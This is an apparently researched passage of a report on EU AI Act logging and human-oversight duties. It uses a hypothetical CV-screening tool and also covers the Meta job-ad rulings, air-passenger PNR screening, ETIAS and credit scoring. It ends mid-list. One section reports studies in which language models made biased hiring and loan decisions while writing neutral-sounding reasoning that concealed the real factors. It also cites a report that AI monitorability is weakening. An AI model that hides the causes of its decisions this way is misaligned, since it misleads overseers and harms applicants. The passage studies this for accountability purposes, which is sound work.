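The six-month minimum for keeping logs can run out before the time limit for a discrimination claim, which differs between countries. In Germany, a rejected applicant usually has two months to demand compensation in writing and another three to go to court. Suppose the tool scores her CV in January and she is rejected in April. She could still sue in September, but an employer that keeps its logs for exactly six months would delete her entry in July. In France, she would have five years from when the discrimination comes to light.

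A chain that operates in France would find it hard to argue that six months suits the tool's purpose, but the Act doesn't tie retention to the deadlines for claims. The draft European standard is stricter about irreversible harm, requiring logs to be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. Missing out on a job that went to somebody else years ago might well count, though the provider makes the first assessment.

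Keeping everything for longer also puts applicants' privacy at risk. Few applicants would want a company to store their CVs, scores and rejections for years, and a leak of a file on 1,000 people would expose them all. The amended Act, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, leaves the GDPR in force with narrow exceptions. The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. Even the six-month minimum does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise.

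An employer could misuse the GDPR to justify deleting logs that might be used as evidence against it. An employee of the Dutch benefits office cited the GDPR when deleting the monthly searches by nationality, which would have been evidence against the office.

One option is to keep the full entries until the deadline for claims has passed, and after that only the numbers of applicants and shortlisted candidates for each vacancy, broken down by tool version and sex. If the groups are large enough, these totals identify nobody, and they would still show a gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates that persists for years. They would not help an individual claimant much, since she needs to know what happened to her own application.

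### When the same CV gets two scores

The tool gave a score of 71 in the sample entry, but it might have given 66 if the chain had run it again. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. The "randomness" setting reduces the variation but may not remove it, and the supplier can change the model's behaviour with an update. A log can therefore record what the tool did on 14 March without letting anyone reproduce it. Punzi and colleagues ask providers whether inconsistent results over many trials are negligible, and how they set the threshold for "negligible".

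Variation between runs can decide the outcome for an applicant ranked 31st when the shortlist has 30 places. That is arbitrary, but it isn't discrimination if it affects all applicants equally. The recruiter can also rerun the ranking until her preferred candidate appears on the shortlist. The log should record every run, including those whose results she discarded.

Random variation also makes it hard to prove discrimination with a single comparison. If an investigator changes the name on a CV from Anna to Thomas and the answer changes from no to yes, the answer might have changed even if the name had stayed the same. Researchers therefore test thousands of pairs and count the changes in each direction. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured the man in 1,750 pairs and the woman in 827. Chance would almost never produce such an imbalance.

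### Written reasoning as a record of why

The sample entry attributes the score to less evidence of recent leadership. Many language models can also write out longer reasoning before they answer, and a firm could store all of it. Evidence from hiring tests suggests that a recruiter or judge reading this text should not assume it gives the actual cause of the decision.

Karvonen and Marks examined the written reasoning of models whose interview rates differed by race or sex. A keyword search and a review by another model found no mention of either characteristic. They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it chose Black and female candidates for interview 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 CVs, its decision changed when the researchers changed the details indicating race or sex. Its reasoning for these decisions never mentioned this effect and gave neutral-sounding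 justifications instead.

In the later study *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden factors without specifying them in advance. They had a language model suggest features of an application that might matter, created versions of each application with more and less of each feature, and checked whether the decision changed. A factor counted as hidden if it shifted decisions but the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

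Across seven models, the hidden factors in hiring had modest effects, shifting acceptance rates by about three to five percentage points. Most of them favoured women or candidates whose details suggested they were Black, and one model favoured Spanish-speaking candidates. Across all the study's tasks, about a third of the estimates had margins of error that included zero.

In one of the researchers' examples, a model assessed two loan applications with identical finances that differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing too much debt relative to income, and approved the other, reasoning that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. Neither explanation mentioned religion, so a bank employee who read only one of them would have had no reason to object.

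These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are not necessarily easier to check. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tracks the properties that let people monitor advanced AI systems and investigate incidents afterwards. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. The report's tests concern AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own, so they are only indirect evidence about a tool that scores CVs.

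It still makes sense to log the model's reasoning, because a statement that an applicant may soon go on maternity leave is strong evidence of discrimination. However, the absence of any mention of sex is very weak evidence that the tool did not discriminate. A better test is to change the name on many CVs and compare the scores, which requires access to the tool itself, not only its log.

### Job advertisements on Facebook

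Two equality bodies have already found, without using the company's logs, that an automated system discriminated. The campaign group Global Witness bought job advertisements on Facebook in several countries, including the Netherlands and France, without targeting men or women. The breakdown of viewers by sex that Facebook gives advertisers showed that advertisements for mechanics had gone mostly to men and those for preschool teachers mostly to women.

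In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's owner, Meta, had discriminated on grounds of sex in how it showed job advertisements to Dutch users. The figures were enough to presume discrimination, and Meta did not rebut that presumption. In October 2025, the French Défenseur des droits, an independent authority that handles discrimination complaints, also found indirect discrimination on grounds of sex and recommended that Meta take measures to end it. Neither decision is binding in the way a court judgment is.

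The complainants needed Facebook to have recorded its users' sex and to show the totals to any advertiser, but they did not need to know how the algorithm worked or what Meta had intended. Applicants to the supermarket chain have no breakdown by sex, and each sees only her own rejection. An equality body could send the chain pairs of invented applications, but it would need a great many to detect a gap of a few percentage points, and the replies would not show whether the tool or the recruiter had caused it.

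Outside tests also cannot identify the women who never saw an advertisement for a mechanic's job. Only Meta's own records could do that, if Meta has kept them. Annex III of the AI Act includes systems intended to place targeted job advertisements, so equality bodies may eventually be able to request documentation on a system like Facebook's, but only if the authorities accept that a general advertising system has this intended purpose. Because Facebook's system was in use long before December 2027, the duties will apply to it only if Meta significantly changes its design after that date.

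## The AI Act's human oversight duty, applied to the same tool

The supermarket chain's next hiring round attracts 3,000 applications. The tool scores and ranks all of them, and one recruiter is responsible for overseeing it. Article 14 of the AI Act requires the software firm to design the tool so that someone like her can oversee it effectively. Article 26(2) requires the chain to assign that oversight to a suitable person. Neither provision sets a minimum number of CVs she must read.

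### What the software firm has to design

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text after the 2026 amendments, which did not change this article. Under paragraph 1, the provider must design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. A consultant's yearly audit of the tool therefore does not provide the required oversight. The recruiter needs a screen that lets her open any application, including those near the bottom of the ranking. If it showed only the top 100, she could hardly oversee how the tool treats the other 2,900.

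Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. So the firm is supposed to look for bias in its data first, and the recruiter deals with what is left. The firm also has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, it might sell the tool as an aid to reading CVs, but it can easily guess that some employers will use it instead of reading them.

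Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The firm can build measures into the tool or identify measures for the chain to carry out. For example, the tool could hold back rejection emails for three days, giving the recruiter time to reverse a rejection before the applicant hears of it. Or the instructions could require the chain to have a trained recruiter read 50 rejected applications a week.

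Either kind of measure alone satisfies the article, so a firm could leave its software as it is and put all the oversight measures in the manual. The chain must follow the manual, but under Article 26(3) it remains free to organise its own resources. If the manual told it to "ensure adequate review", the chain would decide how many hours that takes.

### Five abilities for the recruiter

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". For the recruiter, the list means roughly this:

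- She can understand what the tool does well and badly, and monitor it for anomalies. She would need to know, for instance, that the firm tested it on very few foreign diplomas, and she should be able to notice if scores drop after an update.
- She can remain aware of automation bias.
- She can interpret the output correctly. A score of 71 does not mean a 71% chance of doing well in the job, and the reason the tool states may not be the real cause of the score.
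- She can decide in any particular case not to use the tool, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. She could shortlist the applicant ranked 412th.
- She can intervene, or stop the tool so that it halts in a safe state. For a CV tool, that presumably means that unscored applications wait in a queue and nobody gets an automatic rejection.

If the hiring software does not let her change the ranking, the firm has not given her the fourth ability, even if she studies the results carefully.

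That ability protects applicants one at a time. To find a disparity between women and men, she depends on the first ability, which a screen showing one applicant after another won't give her. She needs totals by sex for each vacancy, which Article 14 does not mention. The stop button is also of little use if the tool has always ranked women slightly too low, because there is no particular moment when she would know to press it.

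### Two people for a face match

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The organisation that uses the system may not act on a match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 does not set a minimum number of people for any other type of system.

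The double check is not required in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, although the rest of Article 14 still applies. This is a large exception, because police and border authorities are among the most likely users of this technology. It lets legislators remove the check where a mistake may do the most harm, since a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

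The two-person rule does not cover the CV tool, and copying it would help less there than in face identification. Two officers who compare a face with a photograph are looking for the same right answer, whereas two recruiters may simply disagree about whether six years of running a bakery counter counts as leadership.

### The person the chain appoints

Article 26(2) requires the chain to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

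The recruiter may have little authority in practice even if the software lets her change any proposal. If her manager demands a written reason for every change and none for agreeing with the tool, she will get through her day fastest by agreeing. Competence should include some knowledge of discrimination law, or she may see nothing wrong with taking points off for career breaks. Support presumably includes time, though the Act does not define the term.

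The store managers who interview the shortlisted applicants do not oversee the tool, so Article 26(2) does not cover them. If they see and use the scores, they probably fall under Article 4, the general AI literacy duty, which applies to AI systems of every risk level. Since July 2026, Article 4 has required the chain only to support its staff's AI literacy, not to guarantee it. The chain could therefore have complied with both articles even if a store manager mistook the scores for probabilities and preferred an applicant who scored 74 to one who scored 71 solely because of the higher score.

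Article 4 already applies, unlike Article 26(2).

### One hundred hours of reading

At two minutes per CV, the recruiter would need 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours, to read all 3,000 applications. That is two and a half working weeks for one hiring round. The chain bought the tool to avoid exactly this, so it will probably choose one of the cheaper arrangements:

| What the recruiter does | Reading time | Applications nobody reads |
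|---|---|---|
| Reads every application | 100 hours | 0 |
| Reads the top 100 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 2,900 |
| Reads the top 100 and a random 150 of the rest | 8 hours 20 minutes | 2,750 |
| Approves the tool's list without opening a CV | none | 3,000 |

No court or authority has yet had to decide which of these satisfies the Act, because the duties have not begun.

Article 14 probably does not require the first arrangement, because on Baum and Laux's reading an overseer need not approve every decision. Reading everything would not guarantee effective oversight either. An overseer who sees the score and has two minutes per person might confirm the tool's proposals 3,000 times.

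The last arrangement is the easiest to rule out because she monitors nothing, but it is less clear who has broken the law. If the tool gave her all five abilities but the chain gave her no time to use them, the firm may have complied with Article 14 while the chain breached Article 26(2).

The case where the recruiter reads only the top 100 applications is difficult. She will notice only unsuitable applicants whom the tool ranked too high. A tool that discriminates against women also ranks suitable women too low, and many of them will be among the 2,900 applications she never opens. The chain can argue that she could have opened any of these, but it is hard to call such oversight effective against discrimination.

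Reading a random sample of 150 of the other 2,900 CVs takes five more hours. She should read them without seeing their scores, which may influence her judgement. If 6% of the 2,900 deserved a place in the top 100, she could expect to find about nine of them in the sample. Nine good applicants among the rejected CVs would be a clear sign that the tool makes mistakes, but weak evidence on whether it discriminates. If the sample had equal numbers of women and men, and six of the nine were women, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time.

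Comparing shortlisting rates by sex for each vacancy requires no reading and covers all 3,000 applicants. It can reveal a pattern that the sample is too small to show, and reading the sample can show what sort of people the tool misjudges. The third arrangement plus this comparison would therefore have a good claim to be effective, for less than a tenth of the reading time. Nobody would have read the other 2,750 applications, however. If the recruiter finds a problem, the chain has to go back to those applicants, which it can only do before it fills the jobs.

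### Who answers for automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier provision of EU law that names a cognitive bias. The provision is odd in a law modelled on product safety because it concerns the recruiter's "awareness", a state of mind that a firm can't test the way it tests a stop button.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that, because Article 14 requires effective oversight, providers must take measures that actually make over-reliance less likely. They see a considerable risk that providers will read the duty as requiring only a warning, such as a line on the login page telling the user that people tend to trust computers too much.

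The Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties, but the provider controls only some of its causes. In the psychological research that Laux and Ruschemeier draw on, these causes include the design of the interface and the information on it, which are up to the software firm. They also include workload, tiredness, training and whether people have to answer for their decisions, which depend largely on the chain. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read Article 26(2) together with Article 14 and conclude that deployers must also enable awareness of automation bias, as far as they control its causes. They call this interpretation plausible, and it is hard to see how the duty could work otherwise. If an employer gives a recruiter 600 CVs on a Friday morning and wants the shortlist by evening, no interface can give her the 20 hours she would need to read them.

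If both companies are responsible, though, the firm can blame the chain for overworking its recruiter, and the chain can blame the firm for displaying the tool's score in large green type.

A breach of either company's duty can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, so an authority would need solid proof. One decision proves almost nothing, because the recruiter may have agreed with the tool for good reasons. An authority could recreate her working conditions in an experiment, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect that to be too slow and expensive in most cases. They think experts will instead have to review those conditions using the technical file and the logs. This would sometimes be easy, for example if the log showed that she confirmed 3,000 proposals in an hour, an average of 1.2 seconds each. But if she spent two minutes on each, an expert could not tell from the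 timestamps whether she was thinking about the applicant.

Proving over-reliance also requires some idea of what the overseer should have decided. In Laux and Ruschemeier's example, the provider promises that each group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the tool selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool misses the provider's target. But selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and the overseer might reasonably let the result stand. In Laux and Ruschemeier's view, the provider's threshold does not bind her, and she has to consider EU non-discrimination law, which relies more on context than on statistics. If she approves the list, nobody can say with confidence whether she relied too much on the tool or judged the case correctly.

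Article 14 mentions over-reliance but not the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgment. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have preferred tolerating human mistakes to letting machines control decisions. They warn that providers could respond by designing tools that encourage people to override them too often, which would harm the people the decisions affect.

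This gap matters a good deal for discrimination. The recruiter in the earlier example, who replaced 12 of the women on the tool's shortlist with men, showed no automation bias. Paragraph 4 requires the firm to help her stay aware that she may trust the tool too much, but it does not mention her own prejudices.

### Checklists and planted errors

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two quite different ways an authority can check compliance. One is a checklist of whether the overseer has been told about automation bias, whether she has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. A company can complete such a checklist at little cost, and could tick every item even if its overseer never catches an error.

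The other method is to test overseers in practice. Researchers watch them work with the system for a while and record whether they detect bad outputs, step in when they should, and override the right decisions.

For the CV tool, a tester could prepare 400 applications and secretly lower the scores of 40 well-qualified women, so that the tool proposes to reject them. Suppose the recruiter corrects 10 of these 40 rejections but also overturns 30 of the 360 correct proposals. She has introduced three times as many errors as she has corrected, even though changing 40 of 400 proposals looks like conscientious oversight. Neither a checklist nor a count of how often she disagrees with the tool would have revealed this.

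Langer and colleagues stress that fairness has several definitions and often no agreed right answer. Planting the errors also avoids this problem, because the tester altered the scores herself and so knows the right answer. But the result covers only the kind of discrimination she thought to plant. A recruiter who spots underrated women may still miss a tool that marks down applicants with Turkish names.

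Tests like this are expensive because they require people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction design, and results from one workplace may not hold in another. The software firm could run a test with its own volunteers before release, but they would not have the chain's workload or managers. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test, because both the tool and the recruiter may change within a year.

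Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by adding a practical test when a checklist gives no clear result. This would save money, but a checklist with the wrong questions can still give a clear result, and then nobody would order the test.

They also warn that without concrete standards, companies could present almost any arrangement as compliant and justify it in hindsight as the best possible one. CEN's draft standard on trustworthiness, which also covers human oversight, is meant to help, but it is not finished. Laux and Ruschemeier want such standards to refer to current research on automation bias, so that companies would have to keep up with the research. Their more modest alternative is a checklist of the bias's causes and remedies that psychologists have verified.

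### The Commission on human review

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a firm cannot avoid all these duties by arguing that its tool only assists a recruiter who makes the final decision. Whether the tool is high-risk depends on its purpose, and a provider cannot change that purpose by requiring a human to take part.

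One of the draft's examples is a tool much like the supermarket's. It ranks candidates, and recruiters can review and override the ranking. The Commission still classifies it as high-risk, because the ranking is a primary input for the decision and could push women or people with disabilities down the list. The Commission also recognises that people may have very little influence on a decision even when they have the final say. In another example, software gives job applicants a risk score based on background checks, and the score heavily influences who advances in practice, although a human review is formally part of the process.

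The draft comes closest to defining an adequate review when it discusses an exemption from the high-risk category. A system may qualify if it only detects departures from earlier decision patterns and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". According to the European Commission, a proper review is meaningful and comprehensive. The reviewer has to consider both what the first assessor considered and the system's result, and the system should explain any discrepancy it flags.

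By that standard, a recruiter who approves a list without opening a CV has not reviewed it. But the standard is not part of Article 14, and the CV tool could not use the exemption because it profiles people. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the exemption because providers decide for themselves whether they qualify, and because a system that only supports a decision may still sway the person who makes it.

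The draft dates from May 2026, and the Commission does not seem to have adopted a final version. Even a final version would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also plans further guidelines on complying with the high-risk requirements. Until they appear, companies have the wording of Article 14, some draft standards and the academic debate to guide them.

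### Whether a human took part

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people, including applicants, the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Explicit consent is one of the exceptions, but a person who has consented can still demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision. On its wording, Article 22 depends on whether a human took part in the decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively.

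The two tests can give different results for the same hiring round. If the tool sends 2,900 rejections by itself while the recruiter reads a sample and compares the rates for women and men, her oversight may well be effective under Article 14. But no human took part in most of the rejections, so they look solely automated. If she instead clicks "reject" 2,900 times without reading anything, the chain could claim that a human took part in each decision, although her oversight is worthless. Data protection regulators do not accept a token gesture as human involvement, but it is hard for outsiders to tell one from a quick review.

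Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a company can meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still make decisions that count as solely automated under the GDPR. They rely on a 2023 Court of Justice judgment about credit scores, in which it mattered how heavily the final decision depended on the score. A recruiter who knows about automation bias and can override the tool may still base nearly every decision on its ranking.

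Article 22 has applied since 2018, and regulators will soon examine how employers comply with it. On 11 November 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection regulators, announced that its coordinated enforcement action for 2027 will concern automated decision-making in recruitment. The action will focus on tools that screen candidates, including AI tools, and on two rights. The first is the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The second is the related right of access, which lets an applicant ask whether an employer decided by automated means and, if so, get meaningful information about the logic involved.

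Each national regulator chooses whether to join, so some countries may have no investigation. The EDPB has said only that the action will start during 2027. A chain that uses such a tool may therefore have to explain to a data protection regulator what happened to its 2,900 rejected applicants before the AI Act's oversight duties begin in December 2027. But neither right requires the chain to work out whether women were more likely than men to be rejected.

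## Automated screening of air passengers

*Directive (EU) 2016/681* (2016) requires officials who screen air passengers to individually review every match the computer finds before passing it to the police, whereas the supermarket chain could let its tool send most rejections before a recruiter had read anything. The EU's highest court has explained what the officials' review must involve, in more detail than Article 14 of the AI Act does.

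### From a booking to a match

A passenger name record (PNR) is an airline's file on a booking. It includes the passenger's name, itinerary, contact details, baggage, means of payment and anyone else on the booking. For every flight between the EU and the rest of the world, the airline must send these records to a passenger information unit, the national office that screens them before the plane lands or leaves. Member states may use the screening only against terrorism and serious crime, and may extend it to flights within the EU.

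The unit can compare the records with databases, for example of wanted people. It can also test them against "pre-determined criteria", which are meant to pick out people whom nobody suspected before. When the Commission proposed the law, it described a drug-smuggling network that used trafficked people as couriers and stolen credit cards to buy tickets. With such a case in mind, officials might look for passengers on separate one-way bookings that somebody paid for with the same card the day before departure. (This rule is invented.)

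A record that fits the criteria or appears in a database produces a "hit". An official then examines the hit by "non-automated means" and decides whether the police or another authority, such as customs, should investigate further.

### What the Court required

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged Belgium's version of these rules, and the Belgian Constitutional Court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022), in case C-817/19, called the system a "continuous, untargeted and systematic" form of surveillance. It upheld the directive only by reading a long series of limits into it, and one legal commentary is titled *A Directive altered beyond recognition*.

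The directive lets units use "relevant databases", which could have included the files of intelligence services. The Court allowed only databases of people or objects that authorities are looking for or have issued an alert about, and the grounds for entering someone in them must be objective and non-discriminatory.

The criteria may "in no circumstances" be based on race, ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or other beliefs, trade union membership, health, sexual life or sexual orientation. The Court held that this also rules out indirect discrimination. This looks stricter than ordinary equality law, because the Court mentioned no justification for a neutral criterion that disadvantages one of these groups. But the list omits sex, age and nationality, so a criterion that uses nationality is not automatically unlawful, although it will often disadvantage an ethnic group.

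Officials may consider how people prepare for and make their journeys if experience suggests that people who behave that way may be involved in a crime. They must also consider circumstances that count in the passenger's favour. In the invented example, a shared surname and home address might suggest that the passengers are a family and the father paid for everyone. Units must review the criteria regularly, partly to flag fewer innocent people.

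The Court required clear rules for the human review so that officials carry it out uniformly. The rules must give officials objective criteria for checking whether the passenger may really be involved in a relevant crime and whether the automated screening was free of discrimination. The unit must not forward a hit if it finds nothing to support a reasonable suspicion or has reason to think the screening produces discriminatory results. If the reviewer's conclusion differs from the automated result, the police must give preference to the reviewer's conclusion.

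This reverses the default in the hiring example, where the tool's rejection may stand if the recruiter does nothing. Here, a hit goes no further unless an official finds something to support it. The AI Act requires two people to confirm a face match, but one official is enough to confirm a hit.

The unit must document all of this processing, including the human review, so that it and its supervisors can check whether the processing was lawful. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025), units must delete each such record five years after the operation it describes, a period ten times the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs. However, the ruling allows units to keep most passengers' booking data for only six months. An auditor checking a record in its third year may therefore see that an official dismissed a hit, but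 no longer have the booking data needed to judge that decision.

Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and the software work, well enough to decide whether to go to court, though the authorities need not reveal the criteria at that stage. If a passenger does sue, the judges and, unless state security is at stake, the passenger must be able to examine the criteria, how the software applied them and the rest of the evidence. These rights are of little use to someone who doesn't know that a computer picked her out. If customs officers open a traveller's suitcase, she may well assume the check is random.

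### Why the criteria may not rewrite themselves

The Court also ruled out machine learning that can change the assessment criteria or their weighting without human intervention or review. Its simplest reason is that the word "pre-determined" excludes criteria that a system changes while running.

Its other reasons concern the officials who review the results and the passengers who are flagged. Because such systems are opaque, it may be impossible to find out why a program flagged a passenger. An official who doesn't know the reason has nothing to check, so the individual review and the supervision of its lawfulness would become pointless. The passenger could hardly argue in court that a criterion was discriminatory if nobody could tell her which criterion it was, and this could deprive her of the effective remedy that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees.

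The position is less clear for a model that learns from old cases once and then stays fixed. Its criteria do not change without human review, so the argument from the word "pre-determined" may not apply. The argument from opacity does apply if the model is a large neural network, since a fixed network is no easier to read than a changing one. A short scorecard that officials can read and approve, like the one the Dutch benefits office used, would be less open to both arguments. But a readable system isn't necessarily fair, since the benefits office's scorecard included citizenship.

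State screening systems that rely on criteria written by people will probably fall outside the AI Act, because one of its recitals excludes software that only carries out rules defined solely by people. Articles 12 and 14 would then not apply to the simplest systems, but the directive and the 2022 ruling would still require records and human review.

### At least five wrong hits out of six

The Court took its error figures from a working document attached to the Commission's 2020 review of the directive. In 2018 and 2019, individual review found that the automated screening had been wrong about at least five out of six people it identified. The figure covers database comparisons and pre-determined criteria together, so it doesn't show which did worse. It also depends on the reviewers' judgement, because a hit counts as wrong if an official rejects it.

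Such a high share of errors does not require a bad system. Suppose a million passengers include 100 people whom the police have good reason to look for. The system finds 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other passengers | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |
| All passengers | about 1,090 | about 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

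Only 90 of the 1,090 hits are correct, or about one in twelve. The system wrongly flags only one innocent passenger in a thousand, but there are nearly 10,000 innocent passengers for every target, so wrong hits far outnumber correct ones. Finding all 100 targets instead of 90 would barely change this. To reduce the share of wrong hits to five in six, the system would have to flag no more than 450 innocent people, or 0.045% of them.

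The Court accepted that errors on this scale limit how suitable the system is for fighting crime. It still considered the system suitable, because the screening had already identified some passengers who presented a risk and because officials check the hits. The Court said the system's suitability "essentially depends" on that check working properly. It cited no measurement of how well the check works, and the Commission's figure cannot be used as one, because it is calculated as if the reviewers' verdicts were correct.

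### What the reviewer can and cannot repair

A careful official can remove many of the 1,000 wrong hits. She can see that a passenger merely shares a name with a wanted man, or that a suspicious group booking is a school trip. If she dismisses 95% of the wrong hits and keeps 90% of the correct ones, she forwards 50 innocent people and 81 targets to the police. Her list is much more accurate than the raw one, but more than a third of the people on it are still innocent, and the whole process has missed 19 of the 100 targets.

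An official who finds that eleven out of twelve hits are wrong may also get used to dismissing them, because she has good reason to expect the next one to be wrong. This is the opposite of the automation bias that the AI Act warns about.

Bias in the criteria is much harder for the official to correct. Suppose a minority makes up 100,000 of the million passengers but receives 500 of the 1,000 wrong hits, because the criteria concentrate on routes its members often fly. An innocent member of the minority then has a 1 in 200 chance of being flagged, compared with 1 in 1,800 for everyone else. If the official dismisses 95% of the wrong hits in both groups, 25 innocent people in each remain flagged. The risk for an innocent member of the minority is still nine times that of other innocent passengers, even though she treated every file alike.

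Even if a perfect reviewer forwarded no innocent people, officials would still have gone through the travel records of 500 innocent members of the minority. The Court noted that wrong hits lead to a careful analysis of the passenger's data. The reviewer also can't do anything about passengers outside the minority whom fairer criteria would have flagged, because she never sees their files.

The regular review of the criteria may not reveal the problem either. It draws on the unit's experience, which is mostly with people the criteria selected. If the criteria focus on a few routes, most of the offenders the unit finds will have flown those routes, and the criteria will appear to work. In the hiring example, a random sample of 150 unread CVs would turn up nine good applicants on average, but here a random sample of 10,000 unflagged passengers would have only about a one in ten chance of including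 any of the ten missing targets.

The unit can still learn from its records. If officials dismiss 499 of the 500 hits that one criterion produces, the unit should probably drop that criterion, and it can see this without knowing the passengers' ethnic origin. But it can't compare ethnic groups, because the directive forbids processing passenger data that reveal race or ethnic origin. Units therefore have to make sure that their criteria don't disadvantage any ethnic group, even though they may not record who belongs to one. Nationality, which the records may contain, is a poor substitute because a Belgian citizen of Moroccan descent would count as Belgian, much as the Dutch benefits model counted people with dual nationality as Dutch.

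### What states did with the ruling

At first, governments were most concerned about flights within the EU. The Court had ruled that a state may screen all of them only if it faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable, and only for a limited period. Otherwise it must select particular routes, travel patterns or airports and keep reviewing its choice. Agence Europe's *Application of PNR Directive to intra-EU flights* reports that several delegations saw significant disadvantages in selecting flights, and that the Council presidency suggested exploring alternatives that might comply with the judgment. By November 2022, members of the European Parliament were worried that states were trying to get around the ruling, according to Agence Europe's *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply*.

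In March 2025, almost three years after the judgment, the European Data Protection Board found that some states, which it did not name, had begun to adapt but that there was still a "substantial lack of implementation efforts". It called on states to change their national laws as well as their practice, and reminded the Commission of its responsibility to monitor them. The Board also said that states may keep all passengers' data for no more than six months, although the directive's text provides for five years. After six months, they may keep a passenger's data only if objective material links that person to terrorism or serious crime.

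In December 2024, the EU legislature adopted a regulation on the identity and flight data that airlines collect at check-in. It includes criteria for selecting which flights within the EU a state may screen, and the Board considers these criteria consistent with the ruling. The regulation does not settle how officials should review a hit.

In January 2026, the civil liberties group Statewatch reported that governments were also considering similar surveillance of other transport, especially ships, and using travel data for immigration control.

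### ETIAS: screening before the trip

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will screen travellers who do not need a visa. According to the Government of the Netherlands, people from 59 countries will need an authorisation for short stays in 30 European countries, and it will be valid for up to three years. It will cost €20, according to Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*.

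Travellers cannot yet apply for an ETIAS authorisation. The EU had planned to start in the last quarter of 2026, but *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (Euronews, 2026) reported another postponement in August. According to *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (Corry, 2026), there was still no confirmed date in October, and any website offering to sell an authorisation was a scam.

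Once it starts, the system will compare each application with databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators. A central unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, sets the indicators, which cover security, illegal immigration and epidemics. Statewatch's *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS* explains that officials in a member state must manually review any hit before they approve or refuse the application. Applicants will at least find out if a state refuses them, and they can appeal.

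A Fundamental Rights Guidance Board advises Frontex on discrimination. According to Statewatch, the board's guidance gives nationality and country or city of residence as examples of prohibited indicators, because they can stand in for race or ethnic origin. An indicator that singled out residents of Detroit, where about 80% of the population is African American, could expose an applicant to racial bias even if nobody knew her race. The advice is sensible but hard to reconcile with the regulation that created ETIAS, which lists nationality and city of residence among the data that indicators may combine. Perhaps Frontex is allowed to use them only in combination with other data. The reviewing official would then have to judge whether the other data made any difference to the result.

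How far ETIAS will use AI is also unsettled. Statewatch reports that eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's border databases, would permit its use, and that AI tools might handle the entire decision to identify someone as a risk. Statewatch sees a conflict with the 2022 ruling, but such use would not automatically conflict with it, because the ruling interprets a different law and part of its reasoning rests on that law's word "pre-determined". The concern about an effective remedy, however, comes from the Charter, which also applies to ETIAS. The AI Act gives AI components of the EU's large border databases until the end of 2030 to comply, so it will be slow to help.

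In a March 2026 report, Frontex warned of a growing risk that the system's data protection impact assessment would not be ready. It blamed continuing legal uncertainty on the Commission, which had not issued guidance due in 2024.

The Ligue des droits humains has brought a new case against Belgium's rules for ETIAS. Belgium counts threats to public order, and even to a single member state's international relations, as security risks. The Court of Justice has to decide whether this is compatible with the principle that authorities may process personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes. Catherine Forget, the organisation's lawyer, says that a risk to public security is "very badly defined".

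## Credit scores that decide before the bank does

A bank may turn down a loan because of a number that no person has checked, whereas the police may act on an air passenger's data only after an official has found something to support a suspicion. The number often comes from a credit agency, a company that collects data on people's debts and payments and sells predictions of whether they will pay. Many borrowers have never dealt with one. In 2023 and 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on when such a score is itself a decision and what the agency must then explain.

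### The rule, its exceptions and its safeguards

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, in lending as well as in hiring. The regulation's recitals include the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The article is worded as a right, but the CJEU reads it as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects.

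There are three exceptions:

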